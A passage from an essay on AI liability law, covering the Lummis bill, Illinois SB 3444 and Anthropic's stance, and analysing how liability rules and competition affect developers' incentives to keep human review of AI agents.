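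A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would give developers immunity only where licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use their tools, and only if the developers publish a description of the model and its main design specifications (PYMNTS). The professional would remain responsible, so whoever reviews the AI's advice would also pay for missing an error. That would give professionals a strong incentive to review carefully, at least up to the limit of their insurance. The bill would do nothing for outsiders harmed by a developer's own agents, since no licensed professional is involved in those cases.

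OpenAI has supported a much broader limit on liability. In April 2026 Wired reported that the company backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that this approach focuses on reducing the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, which Illinois had not passed at that point.

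If all the harm were property damage, every accident in the Pareto example would be large enough to qualify. A developer that had published its safety reports and had not been reckless would owe no damages for any of these accidents, so its L would be only its own losses and lost business. Publishing a safety report costs far less than employing people to watch thousands of agents. The bill would reward developers for publishing reports, but it would reward them for keeping human review only to the extent that dropping it counted as reckless.

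Anthropic has accepted some costs that it could have avoided. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. In late November 2026, the company delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but thinks a more general slowdown has to apply to the whole industry.

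Critics can fairly call this convenient for a company that wants to keep racing, but it is also what the economics predicts. Anthropic told investors that delaying a model for more tests could weaken its competitive position, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. For such a company, the cost of human review includes the revenue lost when customers leave because its agents are waiting for approval. Society loses much less, because those customers get a similar product elsewhere.

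Suppose that, for this reason, review costs the developer twice what it costs society. A developer that bears two thirds of the harm would then drop review once the error rate fell to three times the level at which society would want it dropped, instead of one and a half times. Higher damages could offset this, but only for accidents the company can pay for. A rule that made every developer keep reviewers would remove most of the competitive cost, since no customer could leave for a rival that skipped review. The rule would have to cover the agents that developers run inside their own companies, where there may be no product release for a regulator to delay.
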